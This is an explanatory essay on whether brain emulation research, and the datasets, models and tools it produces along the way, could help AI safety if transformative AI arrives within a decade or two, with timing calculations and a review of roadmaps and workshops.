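# What brain emulation research can do for AI safety if transformative AI comes soon

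## What brain emulation requires and what it produces on the way

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its components and their causal interactions. Neuroscientists have built early, partial models of this kind for worms, fish larvae and fruit flies. Nobody has emulated a whole human brain, and the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that this was probably a few decades away.

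Neuroscientists want such models because they could experiment on them more freely than on living animals. Some people who worry about advanced AI have wanted them because they hoped a copied human mind would be safer than a machine intelligence built from scratch. But if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives within a decade or two, a human emulation will probably come too late to help. The research would then matter to AI safety mainly through what it produces along the way, which depends on how researchers try to emulate a brain.

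### Emulation and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguished emulation from simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the first review of the field on this scale in almost twenty years, adopts the distinction. In its terms, a simulation gives the same outputs as the original when it gets the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, down to some chosen level of detail. A large language model can write like a person, but it is not a brain emulation because it does not implement the brain's causal dynamics.

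Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and does well on subjects the diary covers. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, so no amount of training on the diary can determine everything in the brain. This matters for safety because an imitator's agreement with people in familiar situations is only weak evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones, where the worst failures might happen.

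How much detail an emulation needs is an open question, and definitions differ. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires a model, at minimum, to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate wiring map, include different cell types, represent each neuron at least as a single point that fires, and run at the timescale of firing. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Maximilian Schons, who led the project, adds chemical signalling systems, a virtual body, and connections that grow and disappear. No existing model meets this second standard. Because the first standard doesn't require connections to change, a model could meet it without being able to learn anything.

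### The three jobs

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording what neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building a model from the two.

**Recording activity** happens in a living animal. Electrodes pick up individual electrical spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. Calcium imaging covers many more cells. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. They often capture only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to pick out single spikes in many cells. A newer method, voltage imaging, is fast enough but covers fewer neurons for shorter periods.

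Recordings help set the numbers in the model that a wiring map leaves blank, and they provide the test that the finished model has to pass. Passive recordings often leave several settings equally plausible, so the report also recommends experiments that interfere with the brain. The main technique is optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, so an experimenter can switch one on and see which others become active.

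No experiment has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. Recordings of larval zebrafish come closest, at about 80%. The record in mice is about a million neurons, imaged twice a second. Brain tissue scatters so much light that microscopes can image only the outer millimetre or so.

**Mapping wiring.** This step produces a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. The animal has to be dead. Technicians preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and people correct these mistakes by hand. This proofreading took 33 person-years for one female fly brain.

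Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest dense maps of mouse and human brain cover about a cubic millimetre each, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in them. Mapping has a great advantage over recording because it works on dead tissue, which can be preserved. With enough microscopes and time, no physical limit prevents mapping a whole mammalian brain. But electron microscopes show shapes and very little chemistry, and chemistry determines much of how a synapse behaves.

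**Building and running the model.** The modeller represents each neuron with a small set of equations. The simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires and resets when its voltage crosses a threshold. More detailed versions track individual ion channels or divide the cell into compartments. The modeller fits the equations to data, ideally connects the result to a simulated body, and compares it with recordings not used in the fitting.

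Computing power is not what holds brain emulation back. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China used 14,012 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. But the model did not reproduce any particular person's brain, because its wiring was estimated from scans that divide the brain into three-millimetre cubes, each containing a vast number of cells.

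Researchers lack the data they need for brain emulation, and the gap between mapping brains and recording their activity is widening. They can map ever larger brains but cannot record activity throughout them, and the report predicts that this limit will be permanent for the human brain. It proposes collecting both kinds of data from the same small animals, learning how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour, and applying the result to mammals. Some evidence supports this approach. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength, but that is far from predicting the activity of a whole brain. Schons calls the general approach speculative and unproven.

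### Why a wiring map does not run by itself

When a fruit fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis to feed. The signal travels from sugar-sensing neurons to, among other places, a motor neuron called MN9, which helps push the proboscis out. Even a perfect map of every neuron and synapse in between would not be enough to predict what happens when the sugar arrives. It would not show how much one synapse changes the next cell's voltage, how quickly that voltage leaks away, or at what voltage the cell fires. It would give only indirect clues about whether a connection excites or inhibits.

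Philip Shiu, later a co-author of the report, and colleagues filled in these blanks for the whole fly brain in a 2024 model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. They took the wiring of more than 127,000 neurons from the connectome. For the sign of each connection they used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The neurons were of the leaky integrate-and-fire type, with settings from earlier fly experiments. The strength of the connection from one neuron to another was then

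strength = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × W

where W is a single number, the same for every synapse in the brain. It was the only value the team had to fit. They chose it so that driving the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second brought MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

Despite its crude design, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, including predictions about the effects of silencing or activating particular neurons in real flies. The wiring evidently carries much of the information. But the tests centred on two circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, and the rest of the model brain was mostly inactive. The model also leaves out signalling molecules that help hunger change how a real fly responds to food.

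The model also cannot learn, because its connection strengths never change. It responds to the thousandth drop of sugar as it did to the first. To learn, it would need update rules, which describe how neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to days. One well-known candidate strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Simple versions of that rule fail to capture what happens when neurons fire in bursts. The real rules are hard to measure because the changes unfold over hours or days through chains of molecular events that are difficult to observe in living tissue. This gap matters for using brains to study how creatures come to value things, because people learn a good part of what they value.

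Even in the worm, the wiring doesn't fully reveal which neurons influence which. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time, recorded the responses of the others, and measured signals between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because some of them travel outside the synapses. Biologists have had the worm's connectome since 1986, but one of the best current models of the animal covers only 136 of its roughly 300 neurons and reproduces a zigzag crawl towards food.

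### The size of the brains and of the field

The neuron and synapse counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the recording shares from Schons.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Largest share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 5,000, plus 600 direct electrical junctions | about 50% |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | no full count yet | about 80% |
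| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | more than 50 million | about 1% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | no full count; 523 million in one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 1–2% |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | close to 0% (hundreds of cells) |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. Even the basic numbers are still rough, with estimates of human synapses spanning a tenfold range. The most precise estimate is 164 trillion, give or take 17%, but it covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Images of a whole human brain at the resolution needed for tracing would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, while the world had roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025.

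Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. They acknowledge that the number is difficult to estimate. If it is even roughly right, a single well-funded project could noticeably change what the field produces, and the field has little capacity to pursue every output at once.

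### Why emulation looked like the safer route

The 2008 roadmap came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, which dealt with feasibility and left the social consequences aside. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* announcement described emulation as a formidable problem, but one with a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology might reach. The clear goal is part of emulation's appeal to people worried about AI, since nobody has an equally clear specification of what it would take to give a machine good values. A faithful enough copy of a person would have that person's values without anyone having to write them down. It would also have common sense and a kind of mind that people have long experience of judging. Zanichelli and colleagues mention this hope in a single sentence, as one motive among several. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says that it was the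 main reason for taking up the subject, and that the speed of AI development has since made the idea look less certain. The argument also depends heavily on how faithful the copy is, because one that got the intelligence right and the motives slightly wrong would lack what was supposed to make it safe.

### Intermediate outputs

Intermediate outputs are the useful things that emulation research produces before a full emulation exists. Most do not require all three jobs. A connectome requires only mapping. A network that predicts brain activity requires recording and modelling, so a team can train one without a connectome. A working fly emulation requires all three. The last column of the table lists the use people have proposed for each output in AI safety, whether or not that use would work.

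| Kind | Intermediate output | Job that yields it | Proposed safety use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Recordings of brain activity, paired with what the subject sees or does | Recording | Train AI models to match brain activity as well as do their ordinary task, in the hope that they generalise more as people do |
| Data | Connectomes, above all of the regions behind innate drives | Mapping | Learn how brains produce drives and social instincts, as a guide to designing an AI system's motives |
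| Data | Measurements of update rules | Recording, combined with optogenetics | Learn how experience builds lasting values on top of innate drives |
| Models | Digital twins: neural networks that predict how a particular brain, or part of one, responds to inputs | Modelling, from recordings | Run experiments that a living brain would not allow, and compare AI systems with brains |
| Models | Emulations of small animals | Modelling, from recordings and connectomes | Find out whether copying a brain also copies its motives, before anyone tries it with a person |
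| Tools | Methods for making sense of very large networks of neurons | Recording and modelling | Inspect the inner workings of AI systems |
| Tools | Implants that read from neurons or stimulate them | Recording | Give people a faster channel for supervising AI systems |

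## The argument that only early research outputs can help

The case for judging emulation research by its intermediate outputs is a short deductive argument:

1. Transformative AI will arrive by some year T.
2. A full human emulation will arrive later than T.
3. People will make the decisions that settle how safe the transition is by about T, and help that comes after those decisions does not count.
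4. Some intermediate outputs will arrive before T, and they are useful for safety even if nobody ever finishes the emulation.
5. So only those outputs can justify emulation research as work on AI safety.

The conclusion applies only to AI safety, so someone who funds brain models to study mental illness can ignore T. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that some outputs are both early and useful. Without that claim, the other premises imply that emulation research does nothing for AI safety.

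### How people came to argue this

Early supporters of emulation hoped it would arrive before other forms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011), Anna Salamon reported an informal poll from the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon argued, among other things, that existing knowledge of human psychology would help in choosing whom to copy, and that emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would let them monitor later, less human-like systems. In a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence*, Salamon treated emulation as a stage on the way to safe AI and asked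 whether people could make it come first, as the plan requires.

Intermediate goals were first proposed as steps toward emulating the human brain. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposed starting with insects and thought this achievable within 20 years. Part of the appeal was that success might make human brain emulation look less ambitious to funders. That reason no longer applies if transformative AI arrives before anyone gets to the human brain.

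An online discussion among effective altruists about whether digital people would make AI safer came closer to the present argument. One participant objected that digital people seemed a long way off while AI might arrive soon, but added that the neuroscience they require could be useful much earlier, for instance in brain–computer interfaces (devices that link neurons to a computer). Another participant agreed that aiming for digital people was a bad plan if timelines were short, but didn't think these earlier uses justified it. They argued that anyone who wants brain–computer interfaces should fund them directly, and that neuroscience that helps people build AI probably does harm by speeding up AI development.

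Shorter AI timelines instead led some people to ask whether emulation could be developed much faster, according to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies. It held a workshop on the question in 2023. The title of Anders Sandberg's keynote, listed in the *2023 WBE Workshop Report*, gave three possibilities: "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" At the workshop, a researcher known as davidad presented a plan that might, with unlimited funding, produce human emulations before 2040. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about the plan, discusses a project that would take roughly 15 years and $500 billion.

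*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by djbinder, contains nearly the whole argument. Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and expects human emulation to arrive too late for the decisions that shape the transition. Djbinder adds that if neuroscience has something to teach about reward circuitry or how values form, researchers will learn it long before they complete an emulation. But djbinder makes that point to show that emulations are unnecessary, and does not estimate what the early lessons would be worth. The memo therefore supports the claim that emulation will come too late much better than it supports the claim that other research outputs will come in time.

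### The timing condition

An intermediate output can help only if

lead time + adoption lag < time until T

Lead time is the time from funding a project to having its output, and adoption lag is the time from having the output to AI developers using it. A year spent persuading a laboratory to use a dataset delays the benefit as much as an extra year of microscopy.

Since nobody knows T, the useful quantity is the chance of meeting the condition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it is still to come after *n* years is then 0.9ⁿ, and the median arrival is about seven years away. Compare a dataset that takes 3 years to produce with an emulation that takes 20, and give both an adoption lag of 2 years:

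- Dataset: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of being in time
- Emulation: 0.9²² ≈ 10% chance of being in time

The dataset is about six times as likely as the other project to arrive in time. Each further year of delay to either project reduces its remaining chance by a tenth.

The result depends heavily on the distribution:

| Yearly chance of transformative AI | Dataset in time (5 years) | Emulation in time (22 years) |
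|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 59% | 10% |
| 10% for ten years, then 3% | 59% | 24% |
| 3% | 86% | 51% |

The row with a falling rate matters because some people with short timelines expect that pattern. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's phrase "this decade or bust", which describes the view that the probability of AGI is concentrated in the next few years. If those years pass without AGI, the yearly chance drops and slow projects become more attractive. A funder can therefore believe in short timelines and still see some value in a hedge.

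Three years is optimistic for a large dataset. Focused research organisations, temporary non-profits with one technical goal, typically run for 5 to 7 years on $50–100 million, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*. With a seven-year lead time and the same adoption lag, the dataset's chance in the 10% case falls from 59% to 39%. Twenty years is also optimistic for the emulation. Djbinder quotes Schons's estimate that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s if all goes well, and quite possibly 20 to 50 years later than that.

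The example also treats the emulation's lead time as fixed, but AGI would shorten it. Djbinder thinks AGI would remove most of the bottlenecks that are not physical. The remaining steps would be growing neurons for experiments, testing the method on mice, and scanning a human brain, each of which takes months. On that estimate, an emulation could follow AGI in as little as about a year, though several years is more likely. So the argument depends more on the important decisions being over within a few years of T than on emulation being decades away. If governments agreed to halt AI development at that point and the halt lasted, an emulation might still arrive before all the important decisions were made.

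### "Cannot help" and "should not guide funding"

People who make this argument may mean that a full emulation cannot help with the AI transition, or only that the prospect of one should not guide funding now. The calculation above does not support the stronger claim. Even with a 20% chance of transformative AI each year, a full emulation would still have a small chance of being ready in time, and a long pause in AI development would raise that chance.

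The weak claim is much easier to defend, but timing alone does not establish it. In the 10% case, if an emulation and the dataset cost the same, the emulation would be the better buy only if it were more than six times as valuable. But Schons estimated that the first human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars. If it cost $20 billion and the dataset cost $100 million, the emulation would have to be about 1,200 times as valuable. Someone who thinks a trustworthy copied mind would solve most of the safety problem, and that one more dataset would barely help, could still prefer to fund the emulation.

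Djbinder defends the weak claim. In the memo, he or she assigns about a 1% probability to a world in which emulations are useful and countries coordinate on a moratorium, and concludes that funding emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective. The two claims lead to different choices when options look about equally useful for safety. If one of two such datasets would also advance emulation, that is a reason to choose it under the weak claim but not under the strong one.

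### The NeuroAI roadmap

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of more than 100 pages, makes the fullest case that neuroscience could help AI safety early. Many of its ideas previously existed only as blog posts, white papers and short talks. The roadmap describes each proposal in enough detail to assess it, identifies the risks it would reduce and the data and animals it would require, and recommends next steps. It favours proposals that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI systems can do.

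Mineault and colleagues sort the benefits with a framework that DeepMind published in 2018. *Robustness* means responding safely to unexpected inputs, *specification* means getting a system to do what its designers meant, and *assurance* means being able to check that it does. They add a fourth label, *simulation*, for proposals that try to reproduce a mind with all its safety-relevant properties, which would be relevant to the other three categories.

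The roadmap also classifies most of the proposals by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a brain is solving, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The first version covered seven proposals, and the revision added the evolutionary curriculum.

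| Proposal | What it would produce | Level | Safety aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Digital twins of the senses, and an account of what makes them robust | Algorithmic | Robustness |
| Build embodied digital twins | Models trained on brain activity and behaviour, placed in virtual bodies | Algorithmic and implementation | Simulation |
| Build biophysically detailed models | Bottom-up emulations from connectomes and recordings | Implementation | Simulation |
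| Develop better cognitive architectures | Explicit models of human reasoning, scaled up with modern AI | Computational | Simulation, assurance |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | AI models whose internal representations are closer to people's | Algorithmic | Specification, robustness |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Guardrails that AI systems acquire through training modelled on evolution | Computational | Specification |
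| Infer the brain's loss functions | A mathematical account of what brains learn to optimise, including their rewards | Computational | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Tools for inspecting AI systems | Not placed | Assurance |

Most of these proposals do not depend on a finished human emulation, and the roadmap gives a reason why partial results might even be preferable. People fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and high intelligence does not make a person ethical. A faithful copy of a brain would have these faults too. Mineault and colleagues propose reproducing only particular strengths, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, which would let designers leave the faults out.

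The roadmap acknowledges that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain are critical for safety, and that focusing only on the higher levels could miss details that matter. A large part of full emulation's original appeal was that it copies everything, so researchers don't have to choose what to leave out.

Mineault and colleagues write that the obstacles to biophysically detailed models have generally made them less appealing in the short term (under seven years). But they add that recent work on the fly and new optical microscopes may make the approach worth revisiting.

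The roadmap then names five projects that a national laboratory, a focused research organisation or a well-funded start-up could take on within seven years:

- better devices for recording from brains, in animals and people, including implanted electrodes and ultrasound imaging
- large recordings of animals and people during natural, varied behaviour
- detailed virtual animals with bodies and environments
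- bottom-up reconstruction of the circuits behind robust behaviour, including a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with each neuron as a single point
- large general-purpose models that simulate neural activity across many species

It leaves three other lines of work to ordinary academic research: neural data augmentation (training AI models to match brain activity while also doing their usual task), better interpretability tools, and benchmarks for whether AI systems represent the world as people do. These are the closest to what AI developers already do, so developers would probably take the least time to adopt them. The five larger projects mostly produce instruments, data and models of brains. Their lead time is seven years, and developers would then need more time to use the results.

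By the roadmap's figures, neural recording capacity is growing much more slowly than AI computing. The number of neurons that researchers can record doubles about every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over seven years, that comes to about 2.5-fold for electrodes, 20-fold for imaging, and more than 300-fold for AI computing. Mineault and colleagues think a concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years, which would raise the seven-year gain to about 11-fold.

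The roadmap strongly supports the premise that useful outputs can arrive before a full emulation, but not the claim that only those early outputs can help. Its contributors think no single level is likely to be enough and want work on all of them in parallel, since data from each constrains the others. The seven-year list includes the mouse cortex simulation, which is itself emulation work. The contributors also value the tools and data for their benefits to neuroscience and medicine, whatever happens with AI.

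### Premises that usually go unstated

An output that arrives early enough must also be worth having without the emulation. When Davidad was asked in the 2023 dialogue how to begin spending a hypothetical $1 billion, he listed ways of tagging the proteins in neurons' membranes, a dedicated X-ray beamline for imaging brains, a supply of lab-grown brain tissue, and robotic assembly lines for microscopes. Some of these could exist within a few years, but they would mostly be useful to people who wanted to scan more brains. A funder who cares about early outputs would choose differently, and would ask, for each project, who could use the result if the rest of the programme stopped.

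The roadmap favors working on every level at once, which makes this harder. If a recording is useful for safety only once there is a connectome to interpret it with, finishing the recording early doesn't help until the connectome is ready too.

AI developers also have to use the output, and they may see no need to. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wants connectomes of the regions behind innate drives, describes a similar problem in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He says researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, can build capable systems without working out what the reward should be, and nearly all of them ignore the question. He concludes that safety researchers have to work on it themselves, because progress will not happen by default. That seems right, but it also suggests that developers may not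 adopt an answer, since a developer who can ship a product without one has little commercial reason to use it.

Cheaper sources might also supply the same information. Djbinder points out in the memo that language models already contain a rich picture of human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview and test living people. Djbinder uses this point against emulations, but it applies equally to a brain dataset meant to teach an AI system what people care about. To be useful, the dataset would have to contain something these sources lack.

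Future AI could also do this research, and Djbinder expects it to supersede most of the intellectual work that the emulation field does before AGI. Physical data should remain useful for longer than theory or software, because neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature however clever the experimenter is. Byrnes likewise wants slow programmes such as connectomics to start now.

Finally, the output has to do more good than harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful but argues that the danger lies in partial success, because AI developers would use whatever researchers learned about the brain's algorithms to build more powerful systems. If so, the early outputs count against funding the research. Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at a full emulation would probably be harmful on balance, but wants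 to judge each output by what it enables. A map of the circuits behind human kindness might teach a good deal about alignment and very little about how to make AI more capable, whereas an account of how the cortex learns could easily do the reverse.

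## The case that emulation itself could still matter

The argument that only early outputs can help depends on human emulation arriving after the important decisions about advanced AI have been made. It could arrive in time if a cheaper kind of emulation were ready sooner than a copy built from a full wiring map, if advanced AI finished the research quickly, or if governments slowed AI down until emulation caught up. In each case, the emulation would also have to be affordable to run and safer than the AI systems it was meant to replace or supervise.

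### A cheaper emulation, sooner

In May 2024 the Foresight Institute brought about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders to Berkeley for two days. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports that the participants hoped to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that human-like software would already exist when unaligned AGI became a danger. They compared several approaches, including two kinds of emulation. High-fidelity emulation builds a brain model from a connectome and models of individual neurons. Low-fidelity emulation skips the full connectome and trains a model by machine learning on recordings of brain activity and behaviour.

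| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity emulation, human | $2–4 billion | about 10 years |
| Low-fidelity emulation, mouse | $20 million | 4 years |
| Low-fidelity emulation, macaque | $100 million | 5–6 years |
| Low-fidelity emulation, human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Brain–computer interfaces | more than $1 billion | more than 5 years |
| AI agents designed to care about others | $1 million | 3 years |

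Rao calls these ballpark figures and says participants did not all agree on them. The low-fidelity human model is the most relevant one for short timelines. Suppose again that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and that people need two years to put an emulation to use. A seven-year project then has a 39% chance of being in time.

But in the same report, the working group on low-fidelity emulation allowed up to 20 years for comprehensive human modelling, which cuts the chance to 10%. The shorter figure may be for a first model and the longer one for a thorough model. If so, the longer figure matters more, because nobody should trust a rough first model with anything important. The high-fidelity estimate has a similar problem. Its detailed version lists about 10 years for developing the methods and about 5 for building the first emulation, which makes 15 years if the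 second stage follows the first.

The cost estimate for high-fidelity emulation also looks too low. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives a budget threshold of $100 billion for a human connectome alone. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of microscope. In the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, Djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes but perhaps $4 billion with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve the synapses. The lower figure assumes that engineers can combine very fast optics with tissue preparation good enough for tracing neurons, which they have so far achieved only separately.

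Low-fidelity emulation does not require the scan. Catalin Mitelut of New York University told the workshop about a plan to record the brain activity and behaviour of freely moving rodents, then train a model to predict both, much as a language model predicts text, without anyone having to work out what each neuron does. Patrick Mineault, lead author of the NeuroAI roadmap, thought that researchers might already have close to enough data to train large models of brain activity: about a million hours of recordings, equivalent to a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models learn from). Aurelia Song, of the company Nectome, pointed to weather prediction, where large models trained on data already work well.

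Forecasters can check a weather model every day, but the important tests for a model of a person would come in situations that its training data don't cover. The language model trained on a diary had the same problem. The workshop's own list of risks includes the difficulty of covering all the relevant behaviour and of making a model reliable beyond the behaviour covered. The high-fidelity group considered its approach safer for the AI transition, although it also saw value in combining the two approaches.

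Human data are coarse as well. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) introduces TRIBE v2, which learned from more than 1,000 hours of functional MRI scans of 720 people and predicts how brains respond to new video, sound and language. Stanford University announced a bigger project in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team wants to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. That would finish in late 2031, slightly after a complete human model would exist under the workshop's seven-year estimate, counted from 2024. Functional MRI tracks blood flow rather than individual neurons. Djbinder points out that measurements this coarse average over thousands to millions of neurons, so many different update rules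 could fit the same data. A model trained on such data could be very useful to neuroscientists without having any particular person's memories or judgement.

### What has happened since the workshop

The workshop's estimates apply only once someone provides the money. Foresight proposed a $20 million programme of grants and a grand prize. It also announced a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain and said that details would follow in the months after the announcement.

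The mouse prize seems never to have opened. The Foresight Institute's 2026 donation page, *Fund the science and technology of the future*, lists a pitching contest, a meme prize and two long-running awards for nanotechnology and computer security, but nothing for emulation. Foresight had earlier asked donors to support an emulation endowment, which the page doesn't mention either.

Foresight still funds emulation research. Its recent grants include one to Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording for a project to simulate a complete worm brain. But the grants are usually between $10,000 and $100,000, and the whole AI safety programme, which also covers several other fields, gives out $2–5 million a year. Even if all of that went to emulation, it would take 4 to 10 years to reach the workshop's estimate of what a low-fidelity mouse emulation would cost.

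Some of the work that participants planned was due by now. One group expected to update the 2008 roadmap within a few months, but the nearest equivalent, the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, came out 16 months later from a different team. The low-fidelity group expected a proof of principle in a non-mammalian animal within two to four years. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a fly brain model controlling a simulated body that walks and grooms itself (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026). That was progress, but Eon used a connectome, so the result is little evidence of whether the low-fidelity route works.

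Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own scanning rate makes this look very ambitious. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* gives a rate of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain a month, at which a whole mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres, would take more than 40 years. Eon says it is getting faster, but it would have to average about 20 times the current rate to finish scanning in two years, and it would then still have to build the model.

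### Letting advanced AI finish the job

The more plausible way to get an emulation soon is to have AI do most of the work. Djbinder's memo sets out a schedule for the laboratory work that would still be needed even with AGI. Each stage largely depends on the one before.

The neuron experiments come first, and djbinder allows 3 to 12 months for them. They are meant to find the update rules, without which an emulation would behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. A laboratory grows neurons of a known type, stimulates them in a controlled way, waits a set time, then fixes them chemically and examines their molecules. Fixing kills the neuron, so each measurement captures a single moment, and the laboratory needs many neurons to reconstruct one process. A batch takes 1 to 3 months to mature. Two batches, one for deriving the rules and one for checking them, would take 3 to 6 months. If simulation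 can't replace most of the experiments, the laboratory would need three or four batches, which would take 6 to 12 months.

Nobody knows how many measurements this would require. Researchers worked out the classic learning rules for one type of synapse from about a hundred recordings, but no one has tried to work out the full rules for even one type of neuron. By djbinder's estimate, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion.

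AI could save the most time on simulation. Researchers can track every molecule in a simulated synapse throughout the process, and better algorithms could greatly reduce the computation required. But current simulations are small and slow. One recent simulation covered a single chemical pathway in one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal. Simulating ten seconds of activity took about ten days on one node of a supercomputer, and the changes involved in learning take minutes to hours. Djbinder expects researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

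Mouse validation adds two to four months. The team would scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. If the scan had missed an important molecule, or the update rules didn't carry over from the dish to a whole brain, the team would need another round, which would take weeks or months. Skipping this stage would be reckless because scanning destroys the brain, so a team that scanned a person and then found that the scan had missed something could not rescan them.

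The human scan then takes another two to four months. Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, regardless of funding. Imaging goes faster with more microscopes, but Djbinder estimates that a one-year scan would need about 16,000, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. Production would have to expand enormously during the earlier stages, perhaps before the neuron experiments had shown what the microscopes needed to detect.

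The shortest times for the three stages add up to 7 months and the longest to 20. Djbinder rounds the low end down to about 6 months, a very optimistic figure that assumes simulations mostly work, every stage succeeds on the first attempt, and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment. Djbinder thinks more than a year is more realistic, and a cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys.

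AI might find a completely different method. Djbinder admits to not having looked into this very hard but doubts it, because any method has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through more than a litre of tissue. A bigger worry may be that people who want an emulation because they don't trust AI would be relying on AI to derive the update rules, process the scan and write the software. They would need an independent way to check for mistakes or tampering, and the schedule includes no time for that.

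### A pause long enough to use

Seven to 20 months is quick for brain research, but it is much longer than the delay in AI development that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has outlined. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A single slow batch of neurons takes about 90 days to mature.

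Each much stronger model would bring another wait, so the waits could add up, and emulation work could continue between them. But covering 7 months would take about three waits of 90 days, and covering 20 months would take about seven. By then AI would be several generations stronger, and the emulation work would come too late if one of those generations is the dangerous one. It is unsurprising that the waits are too short for this, since Amodei's plan is meant to pace AI development and he opposes a general pause.

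Emulation would need a moratorium, meaning an agreed halt to further AI development. Djbinder models a moratorium that has the same chance of collapsing every month. If it would last *L* months on average, the chance that it survives a build of *T* months is

e^(−T/L)

which gives these results for the range of build times above:

| Average length of the moratorium | 7-month build | 12-month build | 20-month build |
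|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 31% | 14% | 4% |
| 12 months | 56% | 37% | 19% |
| 36 months | 82% | 72% | 57% |

So a halt averaging three years would probably be long enough to build the emulation, but one averaging a year probably wouldn't be unless the build went very well. People would also need some time to use the emulation before the halt ended.

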